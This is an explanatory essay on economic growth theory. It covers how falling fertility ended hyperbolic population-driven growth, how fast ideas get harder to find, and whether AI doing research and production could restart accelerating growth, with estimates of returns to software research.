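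Output per person in the United States, which has been near the economic frontier for most of the period, has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, and Roodman describes this growth as remarkably steady. Other countries have grown faster for a few decades at a time, but mostly while adopting methods that already existed elsewhere. Japan's growth slowed once it had caught up. The rapid growth of world output per person in the 1960s owed a lot to catching up, so the later slowdown doesn't need the same explanation as the fall in fertility.

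### When income stopped producing children

Suppose that in Kremer's simple model better technology stops increasing the population, which stays at some level P. Technology then grows at a constant rate, k × P. Losing the link from output to population is therefore enough to turn hyperbolic growth into exponential growth, even if people invent exactly as they did before.

The link weakened in two steps. First, output began to grow faster than people could reproduce, so incomes rose. By itself, this limit on reproduction would have removed the singularity but not the acceleration. If population grows at a constant 3% a year, the growth rate of technology in Kremer's model also rises by 3% a year (from 1% to 1.03%, for example), and it keeps rising forever without becoming infinite.

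The second step was the demographic transition, the change from high birth and death rates to low ones. Death rates usually fall first, as food supplies, sanitation and medicine improve, and population grows quickly until birth rates follow. Western Europe's transition took more than a century. In much of Asia and Latin America, death rates fell within a few decades of the Second World War because people there could adopt existing vaccines, antibiotics and insecticides. Many large countries were therefore growing quickly at the same time, which produced the 1960s peak in the population growth rate.

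Economists have several explanations for the fall in births. Jones relies on the earnings that parents give up to look after children. His condition for fertility to rise with wages simplifies to

consumption < c̄ / (1 − γ)

where c̄ is subsistence consumption and γ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. With an illustrative γ of 0.5, fertility rises until people consume twice the subsistence amount and falls after that.

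Oded Galor and David Weil founded what economists call unified growth theory with *Population, Technology, and Growth* (2000), which gives education the central role. The theory explains the Malthusian era, the Industrial Revolution and the demographic transition with a single model. In the model, parents choose how many children to have and how much to educate them. Education is more valuable when technology is changing quickly, because educated people adapt better to new methods.

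While population is small, technology changes too slowly for education to be worthwhile, and families use any extra income to raise more children. Population growth gradually speeds up technical change. Once it is fast enough, parents begin to educate their children, and educated people speed it up further. For a time population and income grow together, because many families are still poor enough to have more children when their income rises. As incomes rise further, the demand for education outweighs this effect, and families have fewer children. Parents in the model who are comfortably above subsistence devote a fixed share of their time to children, so if schooling doubles the time each child takes, they have half as many.

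The two explanations differ in what would happen if technical progress slowed. As Roodman notes, education in Galor and Weil's theory depends on how fast technology changes, not on how advanced it is. A slowdown should therefore reduce schooling and raise fertility. In Jones's model, fertility stays low as long as wages stay high. Since the early 2000s, productivity growth has slowed in most rich countries, and fertility there is now lower than it was then. This fits Jones's model better, although two decades is a short period for testing a theory that covers millennia.

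Neither model fits poor countries very well. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that fertility is still falling in 219 countries and territories, and 红星新闻 reports that the recent declines are increasingly among people with low incomes and little education. Lower child mortality, contraception and changing ideas about family size probably matter as well as wages and schooling. The exact mixture makes little difference to the population-ideas loop, because higher output generally no longer leads to more people.

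### Did falling fertility cancel the singularity?

A popular account attributes the slowdown entirely to this change. In this account, output, population and invention were accelerating together until about 1960, on course for a singularity in the early twenty-first century. Then people stopped having as many children as they could afford, and industrial economies turned their extra output into machines instead of people. A tractor can do the work of many farmhands but can't invent anything, so growth stopped accelerating towards the singularity.

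The usual evidence is a graph that plots the time world output took to double against the number of years before 2020, with logarithmic scales on both axes. The points lie near a straight line until about 1960, when doubling times stop shrinking. The choice of 2020 exaggerates the break, because a logarithmic scale stretches the years just before the end date. With 2050 or 2100 as the end date, the latest points bunch together and lie closer to the line. But the break is real, since the growth rates of both population and output did stop rising.

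Falling birth rates explain why population growth slowed and, through their effect on the number of workers, part of the slowdown in total output. They are a weaker explanation for a slowdown in invention. Growth in output per person slowed in many rich countries in the 1970s, but someone born in 1965 was unlikely to be doing research before the late 1980s. Fewer births in the 1960s therefore can't have caused that slowdown by reducing the number of inventors.

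In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), Jones pointed out that the number of scientists and engineers doing research in the United States had risen from under 200,000 in 1950 to nearly a million in 1987. If the growth rate of technology were proportional to the number of researchers, it should have risen about fivefold, but it didn't rise at all. So the fall in fertility wasn't the only reason growth stopped accelerating. Having more researchers had also stopped making technology grow faster.

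### Growth that needs ever more researchers

Jones's answer was that φ, the exponent for the effect of existing knowledge on new discoveries, is below 1. Write R for the number of researchers. Leaving out a constant, his idea production function gives

growth rate of A = R^λ / A^(1−φ)

With φ below 1, only more research can keep this rate from falling as technology improves. Growth is steady when the top and bottom of the fraction rise at the same rate. If n is the growth rate of the number of researchers, this happens when

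growth rate of A = λ × n / (1 − φ)

An economy that grows faster than its steady rate uses up its easier discoveries faster than it adds researchers, so its growth slows. If it grows more slowly than that rate, its growth speeds up. Steady growth therefore doesn't require φ to have one exact value, whereas Romer's model requires φ to be exactly 1, which lets a fixed number of researchers sustain growth forever.

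Semi-endogenous growth models explain how researchers produce new ideas, but the long-run growth rate in these models depends on population growth. A government that doubles the share of people in research speeds up growth for a while and leaves the country permanently richer than it would have been, but growth eventually returns to the old rate. The share can't rise above 100%, so in the long run the number of researchers can't keep growing faster than the population.

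With land in fixed supply, more people also means less land for each of them. If population grows at the same rate n, the growth rate of income per person becomes

(λ / (1 − φ) − (1 − α)) × n

With the values Jones used to simulate history (λ = 0.75, φ = 0.5 and α = 2/3), the bracket is about 1.17. Population growth of 1% a year then supports income growth of about 1.17% a year, and income doesn't grow if the population is constant.

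The bracket also equals B / (1 − φ), where B is the scale exponent for a Malthusian economy. So the same condition, B > 0, determines whether population growth accelerates when higher incomes lead people to have more children, and whether population growth can steadily raise incomes when they don't. The same idea production function can produce both the acceleration before 1960 and the steady growth afterwards, if families responded to income differently in the two periods.

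### Measuring how hard ideas are to find

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb tried to measure the decline in research productivity in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They defined research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by the effective number of researchers. They calculated the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers, which gives the number of such workers the money could have hired.

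Some growth theorists had argued that research productivity could fall across the whole economy even if ideas were no harder to find. In their view, each line of research stays as productive as ever, but economies keep adding new products and spread their researchers more thinly across them. Bloom and his co-authors therefore looked at individual technologies, where they could count the research that went into one kind of improvement.

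Computer chips are the best-known case of falling research productivity. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, or about 35% growth a year. By 2014, keeping up that pace took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity had fallen by almost 7% a year. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year for maize, soybean, cotton and wheat yields. It showed a similar decline for cancer and heart disease, measured by years of life saved.

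Across the US economy, research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s while growth slowed somewhat. Research productivity fell by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years.

They also estimated how much productivity falls as technology advances, using an exponent β:

research productivity = constant × A^(−β)

For the whole economy β is 3.1, so each doubling of technology makes research 8.6 times less productive. For chips β is only about 0.2, so each doubling of transistor density makes research 1.15 times less productive. Research productivity still fell faster per year in chips than in the economy as a whole, because chips went through far more doublings over the same period. Returns to research can therefore be very favourable even when research productivity falls rapidly each year.

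The estimate for the whole economy is much less secure than the case studies. Official statistics count formal research spending, but in the 1930s much invention took place in workshops and on farms that reported none, so true research effort probably rose by less than 23-fold. If it rose only tenfold, with the same record of growth, β would be about 2.4. Measured technology growth also reflects education, competition and the movement of workers between industries, none of which depends directly on research.

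### The scale exponent with modern numbers

When λ is 1, β is the same as 1 − φ, so an estimate of 3.1 means φ = −2.1. Putting this into the formula for the scale exponent, with α = 2/3, gives

B = 1 − 3.1 × 1/3 = −0.03

Doubling technology in a Malthusian economy with these values supports eight times as many people. But research also becomes 8.6 times less productive, so growth slows slightly despite the eightfold increase in inventors. With these values, growth would have stopped accelerating even if people had kept spending all their extra income on raising more children.

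Kremer's regressions gave B close to 1. The difference supports Garfinkel's warning in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that the answer depends on the period one studies. If φ had been −2.1 since the start of farming, the loop could not have produced any acceleration, including the well-documented one after 1500. So either ideas are getting harder to find faster than they used to, or figures for modern laboratories are weak evidence of how farmers and craftsmen made discoveries.

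The sign of B is also uncertain. With the lower β of 2.4, B is 0.2, so growth would still accelerate, though much more weakly than in Kremer's model.

Roodman's stronger objection concerns α. A value of 2/3 attributes a third of output to land and the rest to people. In his own model, population, capital and skills each have an exponent of 0.3, and higher output increases all three. Only natural resources, with an exponent of 0.1, are fixed. Research in this model uses output, such as equipment and materials, as well as labour. To match that, Roodman repeated Bloom and co-authors' calculation with consumer prices in place of skilled wages, and got β = 4.0 and φ = −3.0.

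That is even more pessimistic about research, yet his model still explodes. His condition for an explosion, with these exponents, is

0.9 + 0.1 × φ > 0

so φ can be as low as −9. Kremer's formula gives exactly the same limit when the fixed factor's share is 10%. The next table shows why the limit is so low, and adds the result of holding population constant in Roodman's model.

| Model | Research inputs after technology doubles | φ must be above |
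|---|---|---|
| Kremer, land share of one third | × 8 | −2 |
| Roodman, all inputs except resources respond | × 1,024 | −9 |
| Roodman, population also fixed | × 6 | −1.6 |

With φ = −3, doubling technology makes research 16 times less productive. A thousandfold increase in inputs easily makes up for that, but a sixfold increase doesn't. Roodman is therefore right that falling research productivity doesn't rule out an explosion, provided that every important input responds to output. But population no longer does. In his model, fertility falls as technology improves, but an equal and opposite boost to skills cancels the effect on production. If population doesn't respond to output, the explosion disappears at φ = −3, though it survives at −0.5, the value he uses for illustration. Even that calculation favors an explosion, because it lets skills accumulate without limit.

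The two explanations of the slowdown therefore depend on each other. In Roodman's model, growth keeps accelerating as long as population responds to output, even if ideas become harder to find. If population is fixed, growth still accelerates unless ideas become harder to find fairly quickly.

### Is steady growth or acceleration the exception?

Roodman argues that steady growth is a special case in growth theory, though most economists treat it as normal and would want a special reason to expect anything else. If every input responds to output, growth can stay constant only when the model's exponents balance exactly. Otherwise growth rates either rise without limit or fall until the inputs are only wearing out. The standard model of economic growth, which Robert Solow and Trevor Swan developed in 1956, produces steady growth because it assumes that population and technology grow at constant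 rates for reasons outside the model.

Population is the best candidate for an outside source of steady growth, as in Jones's theory. Roodman objects that American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at about the same rate. This objection is weaker than it looks, because Americans use ideas from the whole world, and world population growth was rising for most of that time. But it's hard to see why falling American and rising world population growth should have combined to keep income growth so steady.

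*Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones, 2002) attributes about 80% of American growth between 1950 and 1993 to rising education and a rising share of workers in research, and less than 20% to world population growth. Neither education nor the research share can rise forever. On this account, the steady growth of the past century would be a long transition in which countries added researchers about as fast as research became less productive. The theory does not require those two rates to match for so long.

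Steady growth is therefore the harder pattern to explain, and Roodman is right to doubt that it will last. He allows that it may be either a temporary deviation from acceleration or the start of a lasting slowdown. With human researchers alone, the slowdown looks more likely. If technology is improving by 1.5% a year, φ is −2.1 and the number of researchers stops growing, technology's growth rate halves in about 22 years and halves again over the next 43.

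Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, considers what happens if population declines instead of levelling off. Each generation then has fewer researchers than the last, and the total number of discoveries still to come is finite. If the number of researchers falls by d per cent a year and technology is now improving by g per cent a year, then with λ = 1 technology approaches a ceiling of

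current level × (1 + (1 − φ) × g / d)^(1/(1−φ))

The table gives the ceiling as a multiple of today's technology when g is 1.5%.

| Annual fall in researchers | φ = 1 | φ = 0.5 | φ = −2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 20 | 6.3 | 2.1 |
| 1% | 4.5 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| 2% | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

If the population shrinks towards zero, living standards stagnate even when φ is 1, the most favourable case in the table. Jones calls this outcome the "Empty Planet". In the other outcome, the "Expanding Cosmos", fertility stays high enough for population and knowledge to grow together indefinitely. He finds that a society that adopts the best possible policy too late can still end up with an Empty Planet.

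This result describes the very long run, and several things could postpone it for decades. Many talented people in poor countries never get the chance to do research, and the share of workers who do it is still small even in rich countries. Fertility could also recover. But bringing more people into research would raise the number of researchers only temporarily, and for growth to continue indefinitely in this model, that number has to stop falling.

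## How AI could restart the loop

The number of human researchers depends on how many children people have, and people are having fewer. AI systems that could do researchers' work would end this dependence, because companies and governments could use extra output to build and run more of them. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, compares this possible loop with the old one. Higher output no longer leads to more people, but it could pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas.

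Davidson calls an input accumulable if higher output leads to more of it. Machines are accumulable because people reinvest part of what they produce. Labour was accumulable too, until richer families began to have fewer children. Davidson imagines Google announcing robots that can do any human worker's tasks at a lower cost. The labour supply would then consist of people plus robots, and anyone with money to invest could increase it.

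The economy could invest its output in more chips, robots and power stations, which would produce more output. Within AI research, AI systems could improve the software they run on, so that existing chips do more research. These two loops need different conditions to accelerate, so one can accelerate without the other.

### Copying adults instead of raising children

In *The Duplicator*, Karnofsky (2021) argues for the economic loop with a thought experiment about a machine, borrowed from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*, that instantly copies anyone who walks in. Each copy has the same skills and memories, and costs something to make. Some copies of the biochemist Jennifer Doudna could pursue the experiments she has no time for, and others could retrain as physicists or computer scientists.

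In his numerical example, 100 people produce 100 units of output a year. Making one more duplicate takes 10 units, and the 100 people have five ideas a year, which together raise productivity by 5%. If the number of ideas grows in proportion to the number of people, output is about 6 times its starting level in year 10 and about 158 times in year 16. With the population fixed at 100, output would only have doubled by year 16.

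The example leaves out any tendency for ideas to get harder to find, which Karnofsky discusses only in a footnote. It also assumes that the machine exists. It is meant to isolate the effect of copying. Raising a child takes years of the parents' time, and children take about two decades to become productive. If adding a worker took only money, Karnofsky argues, the loop that the demographic transition broke would start again, and the economy could double every year or even every month before it ran into physical limits.

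### An economy run by machines

In an ordinary economy, the number of workers limits what extra machines can add. If machines have an exponent of 1/3 and labour 2/3, doubling the machines raises output by only 26%. Now suppose that machines can do every job. Write M for the stock of machines, including AI systems:

Y = A × M

Twice as many machines now produce twice as much. If people reinvest a share i of output, and a share d of the machines wears out each year, then

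growth rate of M = i × A − d

Output grows at this rate plus the growth rate of technology. Because the level of technology, A, appears in the growth rate, every improvement in technology makes the economy grow faster from then on.

Suppose machines produce a third of their own value each year, people reinvest 25% of output, 5% of machines wear out each year and technology improves by 1.5% a year. Output then grows by 4.8% a year. After about 46 years, technology has doubled and output grows by 13% a year. After another 46 years, output grows by almost 30% a year, the usual threshold for explosive growth, even though technology still improves by only 1.5% a year.

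*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) calls this a Type I growth explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but output stays finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time, as on a hyperbolic curve.

Fixed resources weaken this result considerably. If land and other natural resources have an exponent of 0.1 and machines 0.9, doubling the number of machines slightly less than doubles output. With technology improving at a steady 1.5% a year, growth then settles at ten times that rate, or 15% a year, instead of rising forever. That would still be several times faster than world output has ever grown for long.

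With fixed resources, growth can accelerate only if machines also speed up technical progress. Whether they speed it up enough depends on φ, an exponent that describes how existing knowledge affects new discoveries. In Roodman's model, the economy-wide estimates of −2.1 and −3.0 are too low for an explosion with a fixed population, but well above the limit of −9 that applies when labour responds to output. AI workers that could fully replace people would move the economy from the first case to the second without making ideas easier to find.

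### How much work machines have to take over

So far machines have done either everything or only what they do now. To study the cases in between, Aghion and colleagues start from a 1998 model by the economist Joseph Zeira. Production consists of many tasks, and machines can do some of them. In the long run, income per person grows at

growth rate of technology / (1 − share of tasks that machines do)

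If technology improves by 1.3% a year, income grows by about 2% a year when machines do a third of the tasks and by 3.9% when they do two thirds. Machines have been taking over tasks since the spinning jenny, so this formula implies that growth should have risen throughout the industrial era. In the United States, however, growth stayed roughly constant for most of the twentieth century.

Aghion and colleagues therefore change Zeira's assumption that the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, is 1. If it is below 1, an abundance of machine-made goods can't make up for a shortage of work that only people can do. Automated goods become cheap and people spend a smaller share of their income on them, as happened with food. In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Automation approaches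 100%, yet growth is steady and workers still earn about two thirds of all income.

The same assumption applied to research gives a similar result. If machines take over some research tasks and then stop, technology ends up at a higher level, but with φ below 1 its long-run growth rate doesn't change. Continual automation does raise the growth rate, because a fixed number of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. Write θ for the fraction of the remaining research tasks that machines take over each year, and E for the elasticity of substitution. If the number of researchers is constant,

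growth rate of A = θ / ((1 − E) × (1 − φ))

If θ is 1% and E and φ are both 0.5, technology improves by 4% a year with no new researchers. The formula holds only if the stock of machines grows fast enough to do all the tasks they take over, which happens in this model if φ is positive.

Complete automation is different because no human task remains to slow the rest. If machines do all the research but people still make all the goods, a Type II explosion follows whenever φ is above 0. The next table compares this case with the cases where production is automated. Rows that include natural resources give them an exponent of 0.1.

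| Work that machines take over completely | Condition | What happens to growth |
|---|---|---|
| Production, no fixed resources | Technology keeps improving | Rises without limit (Type I) |
| Production, with natural resources | Technology improves at a steady rate | Jumps to ten times that rate |
| Research | φ above 0 | Output becomes infinite (Type II) |
| Research | φ below 0 | Slows down |
| Production and research, with natural resources | φ above −9 | Output becomes infinite (Type II) |

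If the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1, a singularity doesn't require complete automation. Write p for the share of production tasks that machines do and q for their share of research tasks. Aghion and colleagues' condition for a Type II explosion, when technology raises output in proportion, becomes

q > (1 − p) × (1 − φ)

The economist Philip Trammell found and corrected an error in their published proof, but the condition itself is right. For growth to explode, machines need to do just over a third of the tasks in both production and research if φ = 0.5, and 76% if φ = −2.1. If machines did all research but kept their present weight of about a third in production, growth would explode only if φ were above −0.5, which is well above the economy-wide estimates.

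An elasticity of 1 is an optimistic assumption, and a lower one would let a few human tasks hold back the whole economy. But the condition shows that automating research isn't enough if the rest of the economy still depends on people. Technology would improve faster for a time, but each improvement would take more research than the last, and output wouldn't grow fast enough to pay for it.

### What other growth models imply

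In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, the economists Trammell and Korinek surveyed the literature and found almost every outcome somewhere in it, from a fall in the growth rate to a Type II explosion. In a later version, they concluded more firmly that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically across a wide range of models, because machines could then make more machines. They also concluded that automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it alone.

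Davidson did a similar exercise with models that economists had built to explain ordinary growth, altering each one so that machines could replace labour. In Kenneth Arrow's 1962 model, for example, workers become more productive as a by-product of investment in machines. With an illustrative strength of 0.5 for this effect and a labour exponent of 2/3, doubling the machines normally raises output by a factor of 1.59. If machines can also do the workers' jobs, the factor rises to 2.52, and growth accelerates because output more than doubles each time the machines double.

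He got the same result from semi-endogenous models, in which ideas get harder to find, and from simpler ones in which technology improves for reasons outside the model. The crucial condition was often that the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour rises above 1. Enough machines could then replace any worker, although not necessarily one for one.

The main exception was a version of Robert Lucas's 1988 model, in which people's accumulated skills drive growth. If AI systems replace people and keep acquiring skills at a steady exponential rate, growth accelerates. But if production also requires a small fixed input, such as land, the growth rate rises once and then stays at the new level, for the same reason as in the economy of machines and natural resources.

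The agreement among the other models is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them assume that doubling both machines and labour doubles output. Once machines count as labour, doubling the machines is enough to double output, and any improvement in technology then adds to growth. These models therefore give closer to one reason to expect acceleration than a dozen. It is still a good reason, since a society with twice as many factories and workers could make twice as much of everything.

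Davidson concludes that explosive growth would require AI that greatly speeds up automation across production, research and the adoption of new technologies. Even if AI could do every human task more cheaply than people, he thinks the chance of explosive growth is only somewhat more than a third, mainly because of bottlenecks the models leave out.

### Better software on the same chips

Factories and power stations take years to build, but a company can install better software on its existing chips almost immediately. If AI systems did all the research on AI software, each improvement would add to the research workforce. For example, if an AI researcher needed half as much computing power to do the same work, the same chips could run twice as many of them. An improvement might also make each AI researcher faster or more capable. If progress accelerated this way on a roughly fixed stock of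 chips, the result would be a software intelligence explosion.

The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in the 1960s that an "ultra-intelligent machine" could design even better machines. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* explains that the outcome in Aghion and colleagues' version depends on a single number, the returns to scale. With decreasing returns, each gain in capability is harder to achieve than the last and growth fades, but with increasing returns, capability becomes infinite in finite time.

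A convenient way to express this number is r, the returns to research: how many times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. Write S for the level of software, measured by how much research the fixed chips can do, and Q for all the research done so far. Leaving out constants,

S = Q^r

The AI systems add to Q at a rate proportional to S, so Q's own growth rate is S/Q. Software grows r times as fast as Q, because S is Q to the power r. To write the result in terms of software alone, substitute Q = S^(1/r):

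growth rate of S = r × S^(1 − 1/r)

This is the hyperbolic equation again, with

B = 1 − 1/r

When r is above 1, B is positive and software reaches a singularity. When r equals 1, growth is exponential. When r is below 1, B is negative and every doubling takes longer than the last.

With r = 1.2, each doubling of software takes 2^(1/1.2), or 1.78, times as much research as the one before. But the previous doubling also doubled the number of AI researchers, so the next one takes 1.78/2, or 0.89, times as long. With r = 0.8, each doubling takes 2.38 times as much research, so twice as many researchers need 1.19 times as long.

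The next table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| r | B | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings | Time to singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.25 | 1.19 | 24.6 years | Never |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 years | Never |
| 1.2 | 0.17 | 0.89 | 6.3 years | 9.2 years |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better, so even with r = 0.8 the workforce grows enormously in 25 years, although progress slows throughout. With r = 1.2, progress accelerates fairly gently at first, and the fifth doubling still takes about seven and a half months. Whether r is above 1 determines whether software progress speeds up, and how far above 1 it is strongly affects how sudden the change would be.

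In the parameters of the idea production function, r equals λ / (1 − φ). If some AI researchers duplicate one another's work, λ is below 1 and B is λ × (1 − 1/r). Any acceleration is then weaker, but the threshold is still r = 1.

That threshold is much stricter than the one for the old population loop. In Kremer's Malthusian economy, doubling technology supports eight times as many people, whereas doubling software on fixed chips gives only twice as many AI researchers. With λ = 1, the population loop accelerates if φ is above −2, but the software loop only if φ is above 0.

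Returns also differ widely between fields. Figures from Bloom and his co-authors imply an r of about 0.32 for technology across the US economy and about 5 for the density of transistors on chips. Researchers have to estimate r for AI software separately.

### How far the comparison with population goes

In both AI loops, as in the old one, more researchers make more discoveries, and all of them can use each discovery at once. The other steps differ.

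| | Human population | AI across the economy | AI software on fixed chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| How researchers increase | Births | More chips, robots and power stations | More efficient or capable software |
| Main delay | Childhood and schooling | Construction | Research, training and testing |
| Who decides | Parents | Investors, companies and governments | AI developers |
| Main fixed input | Land | Land and natural resources | Chips and power |
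| What research improves | All technology | All technology | AI software |

Childhood limited the speed of the old loop, since even the children of educated parents have to learn to read. But a company can run a trained AI system on every suitable chip it owns as soon as it has copied the software, and each copy starts with everything the original learned.

The old acceleration ended when people chose to have fewer children as they grew richer, but investors have no similar reason to buy fewer AI systems when output rises. They would still stop if an extra AI worker earned less than it cost to build and run, and governments could limit or forbid building more. The economic loop therefore depends on profits and policy, which simple growth equations leave out.

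AI researchers need chips and electricity, which partly play the role that food and the land to grow it play for people. Across the whole economy, output can pay for more chips and electricity. The software loop excludes this by definition, so its workforce grows only as fast as the software improves. If experiments on new software also need a lot of computing power, more AI researchers will have to share the same supply.

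Copied AI researchers could be less useful than extra people, who would bring the variety of talents that Kuznets had in mind. A million copies of one AI system might have the same blind spots and pursue the same ideas, which would lower λ. But a company could make a million copies of its best AI system, which a society can't do with its best scientist. Karnofsky's imaginary copies avoid sameness by spending years in different fields, and AI developers could try something similar by training copies differently.

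The software loop also draws on a far narrower field. The population loop could draw on improvements in farming, transport, medicine and anything else that helped people live. Researchers who had exhausted the easy discoveries in one field could turn to another. AI software might have unusually high returns because it is a young field, or it might run out of large improvements quickly. We can't tell which is more likely from ten thousand years of population growth, because a B fitted to world population depends on land, farming and reproduction as well as on research.

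### Joining the loops

AI could accelerate its own progress through hardware as well as software. *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a chip-technology loop, in which AI helps design better chips, and a chip-production loop, in which it helps make more of them. Forethought puts the chance that each loop alone would sustain acceleration at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These figures are judgements, and a higher one doesn't mean a faster loop, since new software can spread in hours while a chip factory takes years to build.

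Together the loops can accelerate even if none of them could do so alone. Suppose the amount of AI research depends on software multiplied by chip performance. If r is 0.8 for software, doubling AI research gives 0.8 of a doubling of software. For chips, assume r is 5, from the transistor data, but that AI can do only 5% of chip research. Doubling AI research then gives 0.05 × 5, or 0.25, of a doubling of chip performance. In total, one doubling of AI research leads to 0.8 + 0.25, or 1.05, doublings of AI research. Since this is more than one, the combined loop speeds up, though only slightly.

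The example assumes that an elasticity of 1 applies to chip research and that better chips replace old ones without delay. Both assumptions make acceleration more likely. Still, the example shows why an estimate of r slightly below 1 for software alone need not rule out acceleration.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) derive a general condition for explosive growth in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their model, progress in one research sector can make research in others more productive, as better chips do for software. They call this the technological feedback loop. The model also has an economic feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more research in every sector. Growth becomes explosive when the combined strength of these loops exceeds the drag from ideas becoming harder to find.

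In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues automate all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity within six years. The 5% is striking because it suggests that a software loop needs only limited help from the rest of the economy. The six years are much less informative as a forecast, because they begin when software research no longer needs people and the equations fail at some point before output becomes infinite. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if machines take over the remaining tasks fast enough, so much depends on a pace of automation that nobody has yet observed.

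An explosion in software need not cause an explosion in output. Aghion and colleagues consider an AI that improves its own performance at cognitive tasks without limit. If the economy still needs physical tasks and people can't do those much better, the direct effect on output may be modest. Output rises with the AI's performance if the AI can also speed up research on physical tasks, for example by designing robots, materials and power stations that people could not have designed. Someone could therefore accept that r is above 1 without accepting that an explosion in software would spread to the wider economy.

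Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, built *GATE* (the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, 2025) to simulate these links together. It combines a model of AI development based on computing power, a description of how AI automates tasks, and a semi-endogenous growth model. People in the model decide how much to invest in AI and other capital in response to economic conditions. They can therefore spend output on more computing power, which leads to more automation and more output.

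*GATE* also includes adjustment costs, which make it expensive to expand investment very quickly. Without them, as in the simple equations, an economy can turn output into working machines at once. Epoch AI lets users change the parameters and policies in *GATE*, so the model is better suited to comparing assumptions than to producing one forecast.

Economists have made more progress on the form of the conditions than on estimating the numbers in them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists several open problems for its model of AI improving AI. One is to estimate whether self-sustaining acceleration would occur once the model includes economic feedback. Others are to treat software, hardware and data as separate research sectors, and to explain when a company would choose to automate its research instead of taking that choice as given.

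## Measured returns to AI research

With AI systems doing all the research on AI software, progress would speed up only if r, the returns to research, were above 1. No company has fully automated its research, so nobody has measured r under those conditions. The existing estimates come from software that people improved, and they compare how efficient a program became over the years with how much research went into it.

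A program becomes twice as efficient when it needs half the computing power to get the same result. The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. If efficiency grows by 30% a year and the number of researchers by 20%, r is 1.5. This works when both have grown steadily for a long time, but otherwise the estimate can be badly wrong. For example, a team of constant size usually keeps improving its program, but its input growth is zero, so this method would make r infinite.

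### Chess engines and other software

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) used a method closer to Roodman's. They added random shocks to the idea production function and looked for the exponents that made the recorded improvements most likely. The ratio λ/β gives r, where λ is the exponent for research effort and β is the exponent for how quickly research gets harder.

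Their best data come from Stockfish, a free chess engine whose developers estimate how much playing strength each new version gains. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and doubling Stockfish's computing time adds about 99 points. Erdil and his co-authors could therefore convert ratings into efficiency, which gave them 255 measurements between 2013 and 2024. They measured research input by the number of tests the project ran each day on proposed changes.

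The result was r = 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. That is below the threshold of 1, but if the errors are roughly normal, there is about a one in eight chance that the true value is above it. The fitted λ is low, at 0.39, so if Stockfish improved itself at these values, each doubling of efficiency would take only about 6% longer than the last.

Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%. The simple method divides the first rate by the second, which gives r = 2.4, almost three times the more careful estimate from the same data. Even the careful estimate assumes that testing drives progress, and it could be too high or too low if people run more tests when they expect improvements to come easily.

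Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of improvement for each of four other fields. They measured research input by the number of people who published papers on the subject. For each field, they started from a wide range of possible values for r, from 0.03 to 37, and used the single observation to narrow it.

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Median r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
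| Computer vision | 9 months (2012–2022) | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months (2015–2019) | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Logic solvers | 2 years (1997–2018) | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years (1998–2018) | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

All four medians are above 1, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. The starting range had a median of exactly 1, and the median for linear programming, a method of finding the best allocation of limited resources, has hardly moved from there. Logic solvers, which check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, are the only field whose whole range is above 1, but their doubling time was also estimated the least directly. Erdil and his co-authors inferred it from another paper's claim that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware, and they assumed that hardware performance doubles every two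 years.

The measure of efficiency also differs by field. In computer vision it is the computing power needed to train a system, and in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, it is the amount of experience needed. Neither measures exactly how much research a given stock of chips can do, which is what the software loop depends on.

The estimate of r also depends on who counts as a researcher. In a new field, the number of specialists grows much faster than the wider discipline because it starts from a lower base. Erdil and his co-authors counted people who wrote about both computer vision and deep learning. A count of everyone in computer vision would probably have grown more slowly and given a higher r. Measuring research effort by spending is no easier, because a company that doubles its research budget may spend much of the increase on higher salaries.

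These problems also affect the estimate for the whole US economy. With the data that Bloom and his co-authors used, the more careful method gives an r of about 0.25, but it can't rule out that the measured research had no effect on productivity. Research and productivity both rose so steadily that 67 years of data give about as much information about λ and β separately as three independent observations would. Anyone who accepts the low r needs other reasons to believe that research caused the growth.

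Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives most weight to the chess result because chess has the best data. It considers an r above 1 very plausible for software in general, but does not treat the data as strong evidence that software could reach a singularity by itself. Hardware improved quickly during the periods studied and may have made many of the software improvements possible.

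### How fast AI software improves

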